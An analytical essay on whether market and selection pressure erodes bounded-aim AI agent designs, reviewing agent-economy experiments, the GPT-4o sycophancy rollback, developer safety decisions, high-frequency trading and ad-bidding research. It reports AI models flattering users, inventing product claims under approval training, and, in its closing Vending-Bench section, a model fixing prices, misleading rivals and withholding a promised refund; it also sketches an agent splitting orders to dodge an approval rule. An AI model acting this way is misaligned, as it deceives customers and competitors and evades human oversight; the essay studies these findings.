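In *Economy of Minds*, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026) experimented with selection among AI agents, using generations only a few tasks long. All the agents in a population use the same language model, whose weights never change. They differ in their prompts, which specify when an agent should act and what it should do. Each agent also has some wealth and a fixed bid.

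At every step of a task, the agents whose conditions are met enter an auction, and the highest bidder acts. It pays its bid to the agent that acted before it and collects any reward from the task. Suppose a planning agent bids 2 and acts first, paying the 2 to the house. A calculating agent then bids 5, pays that to the planner, solves the problem and receives a reward of 10. The planner has gained 3 and the calculator 5. The planner profits even though it received no reward from the task, because it left the problem in a state where another agent would pay to continue.

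Agents may have to pay rent between tasks, and those with negative wealth are replaced by new ones. Some new agents are slightly altered versions of rich agents, and others are revised versions of bankrupt ones. Each new agent bids a little more than its competitors in its first auction, which guarantees it at least one chance to act.

The approach produced some large improvements. On a set of mathematics problems, a population built on a small Llama model rose from 15.9% accuracy to 57.0% in its best run and 43.9% on average. A single agent that solved whole problems alone reached 51.9%. Each agent in the population had a narrow role and could write only about 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words. On questions about company finances, a population rose from 45% to 60% after 30 training tasks, while the best of three rival methods reached 50%.

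The economy selected for prompts that earned more than they cost. No agent tried to maximize its wealth, and none could raise its bid to earn more. This resembles Friedman's account of firms, in which profitable behavior spreads whatever its cause, and it fits Hendrycks's point that selection doesn't require intent.

Qi and colleagues imposed the agents' narrow roles from the start, so those roles are not evidence that bounded designs succeed under competition. The study compared its populations with unrestricted agents only on test scores and never put both in the same auctions. An experimenter could test a bounded aim by putting capped and uncapped purchasing prompts into one population. The result would depend heavily on how the task was rewarded. The capped agents would lose nothing by stopping early if every order under €1 earned the same reward, but they would fall behind if every cent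 saved earned more. Rent would also put agents that seldom acted at a disadvantage, unless they earned enough when they did act to cover the time in between.

The replacement rule adds another risk, because the revised version of a bankrupt agent is supposed to correct whatever made it fail. If a price ceiling bankrupted a purchasing agent, the obvious correction would be to delete the ceiling. The population's records would then show one agent failing and another replacing it, even though the new agent would be the old one retrained toward maximization.

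## How developers and customers set an agent's objectives

In Qi and colleagues' experiment, an automatic procedure rewrote the agents that went bankrupt, but at a company, people decide what the next version of an agent will aim for. A bounded design's survival therefore depends partly on whether those people can keep an objective that customers don't reward.

On one account, called designer choice here, developers decide what their agents aim for, and competition affects only how well the finished products sell. A company that believes in purchasing agents with price ceilings can keep making them, however many it sells. On the rival account, market choice, developers have this freedom in name only. They write the objectives that sell, because a company that wrote others would lose revenue and staff until it changed course or closed.

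The designer-choice and market-choice accounts lead to different predictions only when customers start to reward something the developer has decided against. Suppose one company caps its agents' goals because its founders think caps are safer, and another does so because its early customers asked for it. Manufacturers then begin to prefer agents that cut costs as far as they can. If designer choice is right, the founders' company will keep the cap through several versions while its sales suffer. If market choice is right, both companies will soon drop it.

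To tell the accounts apart, an observer would need sales figures that show what the cap costs, the training objectives before and after, and a long enough period of observation. If the cap loses a developer €100 million a year, a developer with €1 billion in reserve can keep it for ten years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed. Designer choice may therefore describe only rich developers well.

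### How customers' reactions reach the objective

Ratings have the most direct influence on an agent's objectives. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models in ChatGPT. The models first learn to imitate good answers, then go through reinforcement learning with several reward signals. These cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for model behavior (the Model Spec), and whether users like it. Staff choose the signals and their weights.

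Training on ratings could make an agent stop treating any price under a €1 ceiling as good enough, even if nobody proposed that change. If managers rate each order, they will probably approve of boxes at 88 cents more often than boxes at 95. A reward model trained on those ratings would give higher scores to lower prices, without treating €1 as a threshold. Training the agent against that reward model would then teach it to keep looking for lower prices after it has found boxes under €1.

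Developers also train agents on tasks with checkable results, and have an obvious reason to pick tasks that customers pay for. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 came from two customers, and many of its largest customers have no long-term contract, according to *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*, a Swedish article in Dagens PS on the company's draft prospectus. A company in that position might well train its agents on the tasks those customers do.

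In tasks like these, the scoring rule determines whether the aim is bounded. If every order under €1 earns one point, the agent gains nothing by looking for a lower price, but if the score rises with each cent saved, training produces an agent that seeks the lowest price possible. Engineers may prefer the second rule for technical reasons. For example, GRPO reinforces only better-than-average attempts, so training stalls once every attempt earns the same score. The obvious remedy is to make the target harder. This could weaken a limit without any complaint from customers, as the removal of KL penalties from reasoning models did.

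Finally, a developer can train several candidates and release the one that users prefer, which is market selection inside a company. If a capped and an uncapped version both reach the final test, the test users decide which one is released.

Rivals' sales can also influence when a developer releases a model. In September 2026, Anthropic was considering a release to counter the success of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to unnamed sources in The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the expense platform Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 that month, ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress. Dagens PS reports that, according to the company, he was referring to future models that could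 fully automate AI research. This evidence is about release timing, so it applies to bounded aims only by analogy.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, and brought in fresher data. Each change looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

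Separate tests can miss this. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 0.3 points higher than a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the difference 0.12 points toward the flattering answer. With any two changes, the candid answer still leads by 0.06 points, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.06, and reinforcement learning then makes flattery more common.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual test sets, which generally gave good results. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. It had to choose between the testers' impressions and the users' reactions, and went with the users.

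The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

Market choice explains the launch well, because a favorable response from customers outweighed the doubts of the people paid to judge the model's behavior. The reversal looks more like designer choice, since the Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy and OpenAI withdrew a version that had done well with users. But the company was also watching user feedback that weekend, so complaints from a much larger group of customers may have prompted the withdrawal.

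OpenAI's remedies leave the same question open. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still a customer's reaction, and it would protect candor only if users came to appreciate candor. OpenAI later promised to block launches over behavioral problems even when A/B tests look good, which is closer to designer choice. Outsiders could judge this promise if OpenAI disclosed how many popular updates it had blocked.

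The GPT-4o episode shows that customer ratings can change a model's behavior against its developer's written policy, and that the developer may not notice before release. It is evidence about bounded-aim designs only by analogy, because GPT-4o was not one. OpenAI describes no level of user approval at which the model would have stopped seeking more.

### Training on nothing but approval

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when no other signal counterbalances the audience's approval. The title refers to an essay that uses the god Moloch as a metaphor for competition that leaves everyone worse off.

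They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each item, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 audience members with different personalities, who each gave their thoughts and picked a message. One training method taught the model to imitate the message the majority preferred. Another, called text feedback, also taught it to predict the audience's thoughts.

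El and Zou then compared trained and original models on 1,024 new items per task. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims and other harmful content, and people checked its judgments for accuracy. The results below are for text feedback. A win rate of 50% would mean the audience had no preference.

| Task and model | Win rate against original model | False or misleading messages, before and after |
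|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% → 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% → 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% → 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% → 5.53% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. The models had instructions to stay truthful, so this suggests that training on results alone can weaken a limit set only in the instructions. A price ceiling in a purchasing agent's prompt might weaken in the same way.

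Several of these changes are small. Llama's 14% relative increase in misleading sales pitches is about three more pitches in a thousand, which could easily be chance, but Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49 in a thousand. The abstract also overstates the trade-off in sales by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, figures that come from different training methods. The method that raised Llama's win rate by 6.3 points increased misrepresentation by 5.7%.

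It is also unclear how much the false claims contributed to the gains. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading with almost no improvement in its win rate, and Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. Human participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%. This confirms that the training worked on human readers, but doesn't show whether invented details persuaded them.

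The simulated customers never received the product, so they could not return a case that wasn't silicone. Real sellers face returns and bad reviews, which might favor accurate pitches over time. The experiment also did not include competing developers. The competing messages in training came from the same model, and El and Zou chose an objective that rewarded only approval. A developer could add a penalty for false claims. El and Zou cite related work in which a KL penalty reduced both misalignment and performance, so a developer that added such a penalty might lose some of the sales gain.

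### Autonomy without an unlimited aim

Some writers hoped that developers would build "tool AI", which gives people information and leaves every action to them. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that agents, which can act without human approval, would beat such tools in the market.

Agents have an obvious advantage in acting, because a person who has to approve each step costs money, slows the system down, and adds less as the system improves. Firms that remove the person therefore gain an advantage over those that don't. Gwern makes the less obvious point that agents are also better at learning and prediction. A system can improve its answers by choosing which data to gather, how long to work on a problem, and which software to use. These choices are actions, so a developer that wants a better tool has a reason to train it as an agent.

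Since then, commercial development has largely gone the way Gwern expected, with reasoning models that vary how long they work and coding agents that run programs themselves. But a purchasing system can have autonomy without an unlimited aim, or the reverse.

| | Bounded aim | Unlimited aim |
|---|---|---|
| Only recommends | Names a reliable supplier under €1 | Names the cheapest supplier it can find |
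| Acts alone | Orders from a reliable supplier under €1 | Searches on and orders from the cheapest |

The pressure Gwern describes moves products from the top row to the bottom row. A capped agent that places its own orders saves the manager as much time as a minimizer does, and it can use reinforcement learning to decide which suppliers to contact.

The move still affects safety. A manager who approves every order might refuse to exploit a misprinted price, so human approval partly substitutes for a bounded aim. Once the manager stops checking, the only safeguards left are the agent's own design and the limits around it. If Gwern is right, bounded aims therefore matter more, though the argument gives no direct reason to expect competition to eliminate them.

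### Limits that customers request

Customers ask for limits on agents, particularly agents that work unsupervised. They can set spending caps, choose how much effort a model puts into a task, withhold permissions and confine an agent to one project. Developers sell these controls as features, so the market evidently rewards some kinds of restraint. But most of these controls restrict what an agent can do without changing its aim.

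| Customer's limit | Purchasing example | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | At most €10,000 a month | Action |
| Permission | Orders over €5,000 need a manager's approval | Action |
| Effort setting | Less computation for each search | Computation |
| Scoped task | Buy this month's boxes | Aim, if the agent treats the task as finished once it has them |
| Acceptance level | Stop at a reliable quote under €1 | Aim |

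One way to tell a minimizer from a capped agent is to ask how it would behave if it found a way around the limit. Suppose ordering €9,000 worth of boxes would earn a discount but require approval. A minimizer could avoid the approval rule by placing two orders of €4,500 with the same supplier. A capped agent that already had a quote at 95 cents would gain nothing by splitting the order.

Effort settings are the easiest to mistake for satisficing, because a minimizer that counts the cost of searching also stops early. Suppose quotes are spread evenly between 88 and 108 cents and the order is for 10,000 boxes. If the best quote so far is p cents, one more quote saves on average

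(p − 88)² ÷ 40 cents a box.

If each quote takes €50 of a human buyer's time, or half a cent a box, searching further pays only while the best price so far, p, is above about 92.5 cents. If software cuts the cost of a quote to 50 cents, that threshold falls to about 88.4 cents. Customers therefore have less reason to choose low effort to save money as computing gets cheaper.

Customers also mainly request limits that protect themselves. A spending cap protects the manufacturer's money, whereas a ceiling that kept the agent from chasing misprinted prices would partly protect suppliers, who have no say in the settings. El and Zou make the same point about deception and disinformation, which usually harm the public rather than the company that deploys the model.

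Demand for control may still help bounded designs. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) summarizes an interview in which Amodei said businesses want models they can easily control and understand. An agent with a definite stopping point may be easier for a manager to predict. But Amodei was describing his own company's selling point, and a customer can get a lot of control by limiting a minimizer's spending and permissions.

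### Anthropic on competition and safety

Amodei (2026) believes developers can change what the market rewards. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company shows that a responsible practice is workable and uses "market-like forces" to spread it. His main example is hiring. When someone joins Anthropic because of a practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

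If he is right, designer choice and market choice are both incomplete explanations, because a developer's decisions change the pressures on every developer. Bounded designs could spread this way if talented engineers preferred to work on them and knew which companies used them. But a training objective is much less visible than a published testing policy. The essay contains no list or count of the practices that spread through hiring.

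Mowshowitz likes the hiring mechanism but suspects that some candidates cite a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff. He also objects that Anthropic races toward superintelligence to lead the race on safety, and so draws other companies into both races. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

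Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of "competitors that do not adopt similar constraints", in a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Market selection acts on this kind of disadvantage, but the warning doesn't include an estimate of its size. Companies going public routinely disclose a wide range of risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the draft that Dagens PS describes, Anthropic called its safety work resource-intensive but expected the market to reward safe systems. Mowshowitz thinks the final version plays down how much the company would sacrifice for safety.

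Anthropic's conduct is better evidence than its statements, but that evidence is mixed. In 2023, the company pledged to pause development if its models became more capable than it could safely manage, and in February 2026 it dropped the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, quotes this remark and concludes that Anthropic dropped the pledge once it became a competitive disadvantage. This is unusually direct support for market choice, because the developer itself cited competition as a reason.

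Amodei has answered similar criticism by listing costly decisions, including delaying the Mythos model, strictly filtering biology requests and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were costly but thinks other considerations forced several of them. Dnews' *Συναγερμός ασφαλείας από την Anthropic* reports another criticism, that restricting access to Mythos was a convenient way to promote its abilities. If so, the restriction would fit market choice, and we should expect it to last only as long as it helps sales.

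An older decision suggests that a delay need not ruin a company. Amodei said at a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. By July 2026, Anthropic's annualized revenue was above $65 billion and OpenAI's was above $40 billion, The Standard reports. One company's success is weak evidence of how delays usually affect developers. None of these decisions concerned how hard an agent pursues its goal, so they apply to bounded aims only by analogy.

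### A delay of at least six weeks

In his November essay, Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The company wants the time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The delay did not follow an incident.

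This is a better test of designer choice than most, because Anthropic acted alone and had earlier given reasons not to. In June it argued that if one company slowed down alone, rivals would pull ahead, as Digi.no's *KI-gigant ber om KI-pause* reports. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus to mean that Anthropic would not slow its progress alone.

It is uncertain how much Anthropic loses from the delay. Amodei called the loss "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Epoch AI estimates that open models trail closed ones by four months, and six weeks is about a third of that. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, estimated that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a six-week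 delay loses as much work as a twelve-week delay would have then. But Anthropic can keep selling and improving its existing models during the delay, so the next one may reach customers less than six weeks late.

Investors did not clearly object to the delay. Straight Arrow News' *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* had predicted that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful model. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The rise can't be attributed to the delay, because other news moves share prices and the same essay proposed laws that would also slow Anthropic's rivals. No rival had yet used the six weeks to overtake the company.

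Amodei has said Anthropic will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by January. If OpenAI or Google has taken a clear lead by then and Anthropic still waits, designer choice will look more plausible, at least for a company as rich as Anthropic. Market choice will look more plausible if Anthropic starts training on schedule with the safety work unfinished.

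## How trading and ad-bidding algorithms compete head to head

Automated agents have competed longest on stock exchanges and in online advertising. A trading firm can lose a deal because its order arrived a few millionths of a second late, whereas Anthropic may keep its customers through a six-week delay. Researchers have hardly ever compared bounded-aim designs with maximizers in either market, so most of the evidence applies to bounded designs only by analogy. It does show which market rules put an agent at a disadvantage if it settles for a good-enough result.

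### A race on the London Stock Exchange

Suppose a trading firm is offering a British share at £10.00 when the price of S&P 500 futures, which are contracts on an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago. The share is now worth about £10.01, so the offer is out of date and a race begins:

1. Several firms' computers detect the jump at almost the same moment.
2. Some of them send orders to buy at £10.00. Most are "immediate or cancel" orders, which expire at once if the offer has gone.
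3. The firm that made the offer sends a message to cancel it.
4. The exchange puts the messages in a queue and processes them one at a time.
5. Either the first buyer gets the shares at the old price or the seller cancels in time. The others receive a message that they were too late.

One firm still wins even if every firm sees the news at the same instant and has equally good equipment, because the exchange has to process one message first.

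In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) studied races between traders using the London Stock Exchange's complete message records for 43 trading days in 2015. These records include failed orders, which ordinary market data omit because they leave the list of offers unchanged. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel offers of the same share at the same price almost simultaneously, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

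The average share in the FTSE 100, an index of Britain's largest companies, had 537 races a day. If messages had arrived at random, fewer than four pairs a day would have arrived close enough together to look like a race. The median gap between the winner and the first loser was 46 microseconds (millionths of a second), and the most common gap was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange before the winner's, because the exchange's computers vary slightly in how long they take to process messages. A typical share's races took up 0.043 seconds of the day and accounted for about 22% of its trading volume.

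The average race was worth only about £2, so these firms depend on winning often rather than on rare, enormous payoffs like those in the Pareto market described earlier. Six firms won 82% of the races and also made most of the losing attempts. Aquilina and colleagues extrapolate that such races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

### When fast enough fails

Speed is worth little to a trading firm if its rivals are faster. Baron, Brogaard and colleagues studied 16 high-frequency trading firms that traded 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014 (*Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading*, 2017). They estimated each firm's reaction time from how soon it placed a new order after another trader had accepted one of its offers.

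In an analysis that adjusted for differences in trading style, firms outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day in trading revenue. Firms in the top five earned about 15,500 more, and the fastest firm earned a further 24,600, for a total of about 51,000. Once the analysis took speed rank into account, reaction time itself had no clear effect. The fastest firms captured more of the trades but didn't earn more per krona traded.

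The fastest firm's reaction time fell from about 62 microseconds in 2010 to about 10 in 2014. A firm that settled for a reaction time of 50 microseconds would have beaten the leader in 2010 but taken about five times as long as the leader to react in 2014.

Faster trading firms might earn more only because they are better run. Baron and colleagues tested this by looking at two occasions when the Stockholm exchange offered faster connections. Three firms rose in the speed ranking and four fell, and the firms that rose improved their revenue more than those that fell. With seven firms, the evidence is only suggestive.

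*Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), an earlier study of American index futures, also found that revenue persistently went to a few firms, and called this "consistent with winner-takes-all industry structure". The phrase fits a single race better than the whole industry, since the slower Swedish firms still earned revenue.

In London, firms outside the top six posted 58% of the offers that traders took in races. Aquilina and colleagues explain how such a firm can break even. Suppose five fast firms compete, an out-of-date offer costs its owner £2 if another firm takes it, and the owner earns £2 from ordinary customers for every race. A fast owner cancels in time in one race out of five, so it loses £1.60 per race on average and keeps 40p, the same amount it could expect from chasing another firm's offer. A slow owner never cancels in time, so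 it loses the full £2, but it still breaks even and stays in business.

Latency races select for speed, and an agent can be fast without having an unlimited aim. A trading agent that stopped for the day after making £10,000 could win as many races as any rival until it reached that figure. Its owner would miss the later races and so grow more slowly. Choosing carefully is a greater handicap because it takes time. A safety check that added 50 microseconds would have made the winner slower than the fastest loser in more than half of the London races. Trading fast without adequate checks is also dangerous, as Knight Capital's losses in 2012 showed.

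Some limits are also correlated with higher revenue. Swedish firms that kept their largest positions small relative to their trading volume tended to earn more, though other differences between the firms may explain this.

### Batch auctions and speed bumps

An exchange can reduce the advantage of speed by holding frequent batch auctions, in which it collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. If two firms react 5 microseconds apart, the deadline falls between their orders only about once in 20,000 races. When both orders arrive in time for the same batch, the firms have to compete on price, and most of the gain goes to the trader who posted the out-of-date offer.

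The average reaction time across the Swedish firms was about 25 milliseconds, thousands of times slower than the leader's. If news can arrive at any point in the interval between auctions, a firm with that reaction time would still get its order into the first batch about three-quarters of the time. Under batch auctions, then, a firm mostly needs to be fast enough rather than the fastest, so an agent that aims only for a set level of speed could compete.

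A speed bump is a short, deliberate delay. If it delays every message equally, the messages arrive in the same order as before. It protects a slow seller only if it delays orders to take offers but not cancellations. If the exchange held a buyer's order for 500 microseconds, a seller that needs 200 microseconds to react could cancel its offer before a buyer that needs 10 microseconds could take it.

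Aquilina and colleagues estimate that eliminating these races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%. The races cost about 0.0053% of the trading volume outside them, and investors paid a little over 0.03% to trade. The 17% figure is a prediction based on a market without batch auctions, and it assumes that firms would pass on the whole saving. Several exchanges have proposed speed bumps, but regulators don't broadly agree on whether to require or even allow such reforms.

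### Why a target return is not an aspiration level

In online advertising, software bids for the chance to show an advertisement each time someone loads a page. The advertiser usually sets a budget and often a target return, such as €4 of sales for every €1 spent. The software then tries to get as much value as possible within those limits. If slot i is worth vᵢ in expected sales and costs pᵢ, and xᵢ is 1 when the software buys it and 0 otherwise, the problem is to

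maximize Σ vᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ pᵢxᵢ ≤ B and Σ vᵢxᵢ ≥ τ × Σ pᵢxᵢ,

where B is the budget and τ is the target return.

To solve it, let λ measure how tightly the budget binds and μ how tightly the target binds. Buying slot i then contributes (1 + μ)vᵢ − (λ + μτ)pᵢ to the adjusted total, so the software should buy the slot whenever

pᵢ ≤ vᵢ × (1 + μ) ÷ (λ + μτ).

The fraction is the same for every slot. In a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid, the software can win exactly these slots by bidding the same multiple of its estimate of each slot's value. It raises the multiple when it has money and return to spare, and lowers it when it is about to break a limit.

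Ad-bidding software maximizes sales subject to a target return, rather than using the target as an aspiration level at which it can stop. Suppose three ad slots would each bring €8 of sales and cost €1, €1.50 and €3.50. The first two bring €16 for €2.50, a return of 6.4, so a satisficer with a target of 4 could stop there. The bidding software also buys the third slot, because €24 of sales for €6 is still a return of 4.

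The extra slot may not help the advertiser. If a quarter of each sale is profit before advertising, the first two slots together earn €1.50 and the third loses €1.50, so the software has maximized sales but left the advertiser with no profit. The advertiser could fix this by setting a higher target or choosing software that maximizes profit.

Bidders with budgets and targets persist because these limits keep their owners solvent. A shop that makes a quarter of each sale in profit cannot keep spending half of its sales on advertising, so competition removes bidders without limits sooner than those with them. A bidder that loses an auction also loses only that slot and can bid on the next, unlike a manufacturer whose agent loses a supplier for the year. But the survival of these bidders is poor evidence that satisficers would survive, since they are not designed to stop when they have done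 well enough.

### Which learning algorithms win

Bidding software has to learn which bids work, and its success depends partly on how its rivals learn. A common measure of learning is regret, which is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed choice in hindsight. An algorithm is called no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever its rivals do.

Kolumbus and Nisan (2022), in *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents*, studied owners who each tell a regret-minimizing agent what a slot is worth and let it bid in repeated auctions. In first-price auctions, where winners pay their own bids, every owner does best by reporting the true value. In second-price auctions, an owner can gain by misleading its own agent. This reverses the usual result for single auctions, where the second-price rule is the one that rewards honest bids. An owner who treats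 the true value as a limit on the agent's bids therefore loses nothing in first-price auctions but may do worse in second-price auctions.

In *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) asked which learners survive in a market where gains compound. In every round, each agent divides its wealth among assets that pay off in different outcomes. The ratio of two agents' wealth is then multiplied by the ratio of the fractions they bet on the outcome that occurred.

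Suppose one outcome has a 70% chance and the other 30%. One agent bets in exactly those proportions, while a rival bets 80% and 20%. The rival's average disadvantage per round is the KL divergence between the true probabilities and its bets:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.2) ≈ 0.028.

Its odds fall by about 2.8% a round, so it would typically go from half of the wealth to 1% in about 160 rounds. A rival that bet 71% and 29% would take about 19,000 rounds to fall that far, which is about five hours if the market trades once a second and more than 360 years if it trades once a week.

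Easley and colleagues show that for any two agents A and B,

ln(wealth of A ÷ wealth of B) = regret of B − regret of A + a constant.

An agent therefore survives if and only if its regret stays within a fixed amount of every competitor's. Agents that use no-regret learning, which Easley and colleagues describe as a form of bounded rationality, can fail in this market even when their regret is low. For example, if two agents' regret grows only logarithmically with time, but one's grows twice as fast as the other's, that agent eventually loses everything.

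The strongest competitor in the model is a Bayesian with a short list of theories about the probabilities, one of which is correct. It gives more weight to whichever theory predicts best. Its expected regret never exceeds a constant, so it drives out any learner whose regret keeps growing. But if every theory on the list is even slightly wrong, the Bayesian settles on the closest one and falls steadily behind, and a no-regret learner drives it out. Tiny random errors in the Bayesian's calculations can have the same effect.

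In one simulation of the 70–30 market, the Bayesian's closest theory was 80–20. During the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half of the wealth about half of the time. By the second half of a million-round run, its no-regret rival held almost all the wealth almost all the time, so someone choosing between them after a short trial could have picked the eventual loser.

Some restraint helps an agent in this market. Easley and colleagues propose a Bayesian agent that never lets its weight on any theory fall to zero. The minimum weight shrinks over time, so in a stable market the precaution adds only a bounded amount of regret and the agent should still survive. When the probabilities change, it recovers much faster than an ordinary Bayesian, which may have put almost no weight on the theory that is now true.

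The market also bankrupts agents that maximize their expected wealth in the next round. If each euro bet on the 70% outcome pays €2, such an agent will bet everything on that outcome, and it has a 97% chance of going bankrupt within ten rounds. The surviving agents are maximizers too, but they maximize their average growth rate. That objective takes ruin into account, so they spread their bets.

These results depend on compounding. Easley and colleagues note that in auctions and retail pricing, payoffs often just add up from one period to the next. A slower learner can then keep earning a little each period without going extinct, unless its past profits determine its future budget. The same distinction applies to purchasing agents. A capped agent that pays 95 cents a box can fill as many orders next month as this month. If the manufacturer instead divided next month's orders among agents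 according to what each had saved, the 7-cent difference would compound.

### Random traders in a well-designed market

Market rules can produce much of what economists usually credit to clever traders. In *The importance of structural rationality*, Sunder describes an experiment that he and Dan Gode published in 1993. Six buyers and six sellers traded an unnamed good in a double auction, where buyers announce bids, sellers announce asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid and an asking price meet. Sellers knew only their own costs, and buyers knew only what the good was worth to them. Economic theory predicted a price of $82 to $86, and student traders soon reached that range.

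Gode and Sunder then replaced the students with programs whose strategy was one line of code. Each seller's program asked a random price between its cost and $200, and each buyer's program bid a random amount between zero and its value. The programs had no memory and didn't maximize anything, but they never offered to trade at a loss. Prices varied more than they had with students but still came close to the predicted level. The market achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, practically the same as with people. Gode and Sunder spent months looking for a bug that would explain this and didn't find one.

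This is partly because the auction matches high bids with low asking prices, so the traders with the most to gain are the most likely to trade. The ban on losses also matters, because prices were far more erratic when the programs could bid anything. In a simplified mathematical model, efficiency ranged from about 80% to 100%, depending on how many traders could not trade profitably at the equilibrium price.

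These "zero-intelligence" traders resemble satisficers whose aspiration is to break even. Their success in this market doesn't show that they would survive among better traders, because efficiency measures the total gain, not how it is divided. A seller with a cost of $34 that picks its asking price at random will ask less than $82 about 29% of the time. A patient buyer could wait for those prices and take most of the seller's profit. So a market of simple agents can serve everyone well and still reward the first maximizer that enters.

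### Language-model agents in simulated markets

Experimenters have begun to put language models into such markets. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect people to use AI agents partly to make better decisions and partly to make similar or even worse ones with much less effort. People who mainly want to save effort might tolerate a purchasing agent that missed the lowest price. But Shahidi and colleagues also note that an agent's time costs almost nothing, so saving effort gives a purchasing agent little reason to stop searching early.

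Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulates a market in which some agents buy on behalf of customers and others sell on behalf of businesses. The buying agents search for businesses, message them, and choose an offer. With ideal search results, agents built on frontier models came close to the best possible outcome for customers, but they did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favored the first offer they received, which gave fast replies a 10- to 30-fold advantage over better quality.

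The experimenters had not asked the buyers to satisfice, but a buyer that takes the first acceptable offer behaves much like a satisficer. When many buyers do this, sellers have a reason to compete on speed, as in a latency race. Bounded agents on one side of a market can thus increase competitive pressure on the other side. A shopping agent could reduce that pressure by collecting offers for a minute before considering any of them, as in a batch auction.

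In Vending-Bench Arena, run by the company Andon Labs, several models manage competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year. They order stock, set prices, and can email and trade with one another. Each model's score is the money it has at the end. Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that in the single-player version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 started with $500 and finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

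Andon Labs also described how Opus 4.6 made its money. In the Arena, it persuaded competitors to fix prices, directed them to expensive suppliers while keeping its good ones secret, and sold stock at a large markup to a rival that had run short. In the single-player game, it promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay. The instructions told the model to do whatever it took to maximize its final balance, so this tested maximizers under competition, and the most ruthless one did very well.

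Like El and Zou's experiment, the simulation left out many of the consequences a real seller can face for misconduct. It ended after a year, and no competition authority investigated the price-fixing. A longer simulation could include such consequences, but its designers would have to choose how severe to make them, and that choice might determine which agent won.

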